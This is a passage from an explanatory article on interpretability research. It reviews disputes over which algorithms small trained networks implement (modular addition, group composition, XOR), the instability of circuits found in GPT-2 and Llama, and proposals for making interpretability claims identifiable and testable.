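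Less specific evidence could have misled them. When they kept only one circle of the Pizza network, the Clock formula still explained about 75% of the variation in its outputs. A researcher who knew only the Clock algorithm would have found the expected circles, correct answers and a fairly good fit. The Pizza formula explained 99%, but nobody could have made that comparison before thinking of the Pizza algorithm. There may be more algorithms to find, since only about a third of the one-layer networks had clean circles. The others arranged the numbers in lines or more complicated curves, and the paper leaves their algorithms for later work.

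The Pizza network probably also contained a vestige. Each of its three main circles had a companion circle that worked best on the pairs the main circle handled worst. The main circles alone gave 99.7% accuracy, and the companions alone gave 16.7%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the companions formed early in training and compensated for the main circles' weaknesses, and that weight decay later removed most of the companions' influence but left them visible.

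Clock and Pizza may also be two versions of one algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both approximate the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from several of its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that has a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In one of Zhong and colleagues' Pizza networks, a neuron that responded strongly to a number also responded to the numbers 4 above and below it. Groups of neurons with different spacings together picked out the answer. If this is right, the two accounts conflict about how the network calculates but agree on a more general description.

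### Matrices or cosets

A second dispute concerns networks that combine reorderings. Five items can be reordered in 120 ways, and performing any two of these in sequence is equivalent to performing a single one of the 120. The 120 reorderings form what mathematicians call a group. A network with one hidden layer was trained to take two reorderings and output the single equivalent one.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network does this with matrices. Mathematicians can assign each reordering $a$ a matrix $\rho(a)$ so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to performing one reordering after the other. In this account, the network looks up the matrices for $a$ and $b$, multiplies them, and gives each candidate answer $c$ the score

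$$\operatorname{tr}\,\rho(a\,b\,c^{-1})$$

Here $c^{-1}$ is the reordering that undoes $c$, and tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If $c$ is correct, $c^{-1}$ undoes $ab$ exactly, and the trace is as large as possible. The Clock algorithm is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

Chughtai and colleagues gave four kinds of evidence. Traces explained 85% of the variation in the network's outputs, the input and output weights looked like tables of matrices, the hidden neurons seemed to contain the product, and the network performed very poorly without the parts involved.

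In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on the same task and concluded that it does not multiply matrices. They proposed that each neuron checks a simple fact about a reordering, such as whether it moves the item in place 5 to place 1. All the reorderings for which such a fact is true form a coset.

Suppose the first reordering moves the item in place 5 to place $i$, and the second moves whatever is in place $j$ to place 1. The item ends up in place 1 only if $i = j$. One neuron received two inputs. The first was $-4, -2, 0, 2$ or $4$ for $i = 1$ to $5$, and the second was $4, 2, 0, -2$ or $-4$ for $j = 1$ to $5$, so they cancel exactly when $i = j$. Twenty-five such facts, one for each pair of starting and ending places, identify the whole reordering.

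The two accounts predict almost the same outputs. In the simplest matrices for reorderings, the trace counts the items that stay in place, so $\operatorname{tr}\,\rho(abc^{-1})$ counts the places where the correct answer and the candidate agree. A network that counted shared facts would get the same number. If the correct order is 2 1 3 4 5 and the candidate is 1 2 3 4 5, both methods give 3. (The matrices that Chughtai and colleagues found most important give 2, because their trace is always one lower.) Other findings do distinguish the accounts:

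| Finding | Expected if the network multiplies matrices? | Expected if it checks cosets? |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs follow the trace | yes | yes |
| Removing the parts each account names ruins accuracy | yes | yes |
| Most neurons' inputs take only a few values, one per coset | no | yes |
| Replacing each neuron's activation function with an absolute value lowers the loss | no | yes |

The last finding came from a deliberate test that replaced the neurons' activation function with an absolute value. The original neurons output zero for any negative input, so a single neuron can't distinguish a sum of zero from a negative sum. The absolute value does distinguish them, so it should make the check for cosets more reliable. After the replacement, the average loss of 128 networks fell from about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $4 \times 10^{-13}$. Stander and colleagues also found no tables of matrices and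 no matrix multiplication, except for a one-dimensional case that records whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both groups had missed. The network learns a small set of vectors that the matrices only shuffle among themselves. For the most important matrices, there are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A neuron's input from reordering $x$ has the form

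$$b^{\top}\rho(x)\,a$$

where $b$ is one of these vectors and $a$ is fixed. The formula contains the matrix $\rho(x)$, so the weights look like the matrices that Chughtai and colleagues described. But multiplying $b$ by the matrix can only produce one of the five vectors, so the input has at most five values, one for each coset. Both groups had seen real consequences of this structure.

Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by turning it into a proof. They wrote a program that uses the explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy without trying every input. The guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, but a bad explanation makes it weaker. Their explanation gave a guarantee of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, three times faster than trying every input. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone. The guarantees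 for the other 55% of networks may be weaker because the explanation is incomplete or because the calculation is too cautious.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

These disputes involved two or three explanations that people had thought of. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) used networks small enough to search systematically for all explanations of certain kinds. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

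First, they searched for circuits by running every possible sub-network on its own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Then they looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, so that the gates together explained the output. They found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

A neuron can have several interpretations because the researcher chooses which activations count as 1. If a neuron adds its two inputs, its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if the threshold for counting as 1 is 0.5, and an AND gate if the threshold is 1.5.

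They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that matched its steps under interchange interventions. They tried only two algorithms on this network, and both matched perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches while varying the network and its training:

- **Size.** As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.
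- **Number of tasks.** Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but there was no clear further reduction beyond four gates.
- **Length of training.** Training to a very low loss slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted. Even some untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations.
- **Noise.** Adding noise to the training inputs roughly halved the number of perfect circuits but more than doubled the total number of interpretations.

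Some of these explanations are more alike than the totals suggest. In one network, four algorithms matched, but two of them, "at least one input is on, and not both" and "it is not the case that both or neither are on", used the same neurons with the meanings of 0 and 1 swapped. The search also allowed only logic gates, so it could not describe the neuron that adds its inputs as doing addition, which may be the best description.

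Still, many of the differences were real, such as which of two neurons carried out a step. The problem also appeared in a somewhat larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, whose last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can search a large language model this way. Méloux and colleagues accept that such models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who believes the problem disappears with size has to show why.

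### Circuits that change with the data and settings

In larger models, researchers can at least check whether repeated searches for a circuit return the same one. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) did this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* for GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks, including the indirect-object and greater-than tasks. Overlap is again the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

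To imitate the effect of a limited sample, the researchers drew 100 new datasets from the original examples, allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit in each. The average overlap between circuits was 0.56, compared with about 0.8 when they generated new examples or reworded the prompts.

Changing the search settings could have a much larger effect. On the greater-than task, two reasonable sets of settings produced circuits of 28 and 10 connections in one Llama model. The circuits shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086. Each circuit gave the same answer as the full model on about 80% of prompts.

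On the indirect-object task, the overlap between two circuits was as low as 0.071. This is weaker evidence of rival explanations because none of those circuits was a good explanation. They disagreed with the model on about 70% to 80% of prompts.

Some of the instability came from the model itself. For each prompt, the researchers calculated the exact effect of removing each connection in GPT-2 Small. For a typical connection, the standard deviation of this effect across prompts was about half its average. With the fast approximation that most searches use, the standard deviation was larger, often greater than the average. A search uses these uncertain scores to decide whether to keep each connection, so small changes in the scores can produce a different circuit.

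Méloux and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a circuit also report its average overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They also warn that instability doesn't prove that several explanations are equally good, because a better method or more data might lead to a single circuit.

### Four ways to go wrong

A question about a network is identifiable if the evidence gathered allows only one answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats identifiability as a property of the whole investigation: which questions the researcher asks of the network, which kinds of explanation are allowed, and how the researcher measures error. The same network may have a unique explanation in one study and thousands in another. The paper distinguishes a lack of identifiability from three other failures:

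| Failure | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | A circuit changes when the researcher resamples the prompts | More data, correction for the number of tests, reported uncertainty |
| Poor fit | The best circuit found disagrees with the model on most prompts | Reporting the remaining error, allowing other kinds of explanation |
| Several equally good explanations | 85 circuits compute XOR perfectly | New interventions, or limits on the kinds of explanation allowed |
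| A measurement that does not match the claim | A probe can read tense, and the researcher concludes that the network uses tense | Testing the actual claim, or making a weaker one |

More data of the same kind can't fix the third failure, because all the explanations already fit. A new kind of intervention may help, since each additional question can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly. For the same reason, asking fewer questions can't make the explanation unique. Narrowing the behaviour under study may make a claim easier to test, but it also removes evidence that could have distinguished between the explanations.

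The paper recommends that a study state what behaviour it explains, on which inputs, what kinds of explanation it considered and how it measured error. The study should also report how much error remains, how much the result varies, which controls it used and which alternatives it has not ruled out. If several explanations fit equally well, it should report all of them. Researchers can still choose questions that favour their preferred explanation, but readers will be able to see that they did. The paper does not require researchers to use its formal notation, but they should be able to state their choices.

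### Five steps from a pattern to a mechanism

Hu and colleagues organise the problem by the kind of conclusion a researcher wants to draw. They start from a general warning that every result depends on how someone measured it, and then give five principles:

1. Treat the choice of what to explain, such as a neuron, head or circuit, as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish information that is present from information that the network uses.
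3. Distinguish a component that matters from one whose role is known.
4. Distinguish the roles of individual components from the way they work together.
5. Find out what stays the same under other conditions, then reconsider the original choice of what to explain.

Their examples for the third and fourth principles come from neuroscience. A zebra finch stops singing when experimenters suddenly silence a certain brain region, but if they destroy the region permanently, the bird loses its song only temporarily. Sudden silencing disrupts other regions that can work without the silenced one once they have adjusted, so the first experiment alone would be misleading about the region's role.

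In mice, activity on both sides of one brain area predicts the animal's next movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the right pattern, but when they silenced both, activity did not recover before the movement. This showed that each side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which studying one side alone could not have revealed.

### Testing the claim that "head 5 tracks negation"

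Suppose a researcher notices that head 5 of a language model attends strongly to "not" when the model completes "The door is not open, so it is" with "closed". The researcher writes that "head 5 tracks negation". This claim could mean that the head attends to the word "not", that its output shows whether a sentence is negated, or that the model relies on this output to choose "closed".

The researcher should first settle on a behaviour and a measure, for example the logit of "closed" minus the logit of "open" on short English sentences containing one "not". Each part of the claim then needs its own experiment:

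| Part of the claim | Experiment | If the result is positive | If it is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attention pattern is about negation, and the model learned it | Control: replace "not" with "now", try "never" and "nobody", and repeat on randomised networks | The trained head responds to negation words in general | The head may follow a position or a single word, or the architecture may produce the pattern |
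| Head 5 is the right thing to explain | Control: look for the same information in other heads | Only head 5 carries it | The information is spread out, and the claim is too narrow |
| The model uses the head | Removal: replace its output with an average over sentences with and without "not", and compare with similar heads | The model needs the head for this behaviour | The head is unused, or other heads can replace it |
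| The head signals that the meaning is reversed | Insertion: copy its output from "The door is not open" into the run on "The door is now open" | The output can make the model answer "closed" | The head does something else, or the signal needs several heads |
| A particular later component reads the signal | Insertion: change only the connection between the two | The signal can take this route | It takes another route |
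| Training reliably produces such a head | Replication: repeat the tests on models with other seeds, looking for the function in any head | The claim extends to this training procedure | It holds only for this model, or other models divide the work differently |

If insertion works but removal does nothing, the model may have backup heads, or the inserted value may act through a pathway that is normally inactive. Removing head 5 together with likely backups would test the first possibility. Checking whether later neurons stay within their normal range would partly test the second. If removal does damage but insertion does nothing, the head may supply something the model needs for every sentence, so the researcher should also remove it on sentences without "not".

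Even if all six experiments succeed, the head could be signaling either that the word "not" is present or that the sentence as a whole is negative. These explanations make the same predictions for every sentence with one "not". They make different predictions for "It is not true that the door is not open", which contains the word twice but means that the door is open. If the model handles such sentences correctly, the researcher can copy the head's output from this one into "The door is now open". An answer of "closed" would support the first explanation, and "open" would support the second. Without this experiment, the study should report both explanations.

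None of these experiments shows that the model needed head 5 to learn about negation. That would require suppressing such heads during training.

### Is there one true explanation?

Realists believe that a network implements one particular algorithm and that interpretability should find it. Finding many explanations that fit doesn't refute this view, since most of them could be false. The group-composition dispute even gives it some support, because further work found a structure that explained both sides' observations. But finding the true algorithm requires evidence that singles it out, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that identifiability matters more to realists than to anyone else.

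Others judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict or control a network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* points out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make identical predictions. If two explanations of a network always led to the same predictions and successful edits, an engineer would have no practical reason to choose between them.

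In practice, rival explanations often agree only on the tests researchers have tried. The Clock and Pizza algorithms give the same sums, but only the Pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. An engineer who needs to know where a network will fail has a reason to tell them apart. Tests of an explanation's usefulness also need controls, because an explanation of a random network might score just as well on a poorly designed test.

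A third approach is to choose the simplest explanation, as scientists routinely do. This is a reasonable way to narrow the candidates, but it often leaves more than one. In the network that outputs A or B, the two smallest circuits are mirror images, so they are equally simple. The simplest explanation can also be wrong, since both of those circuits leave out a component that the full network uses. Méloux and colleagues ask whether anyone should reject a completely different explanation just because it has one more neuron.

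*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses. Stander and colleagues began by "staring at the weights and activations" of their networks and noticed a neuron whose inputs took only a few values. Requiring controls and error estimates at that stage might have slowed them down without making the observation more useful. They treated their coset explanation as a hypothesis until they had tested it with interventions, and the exemption is reasonable for researchers who do the same.
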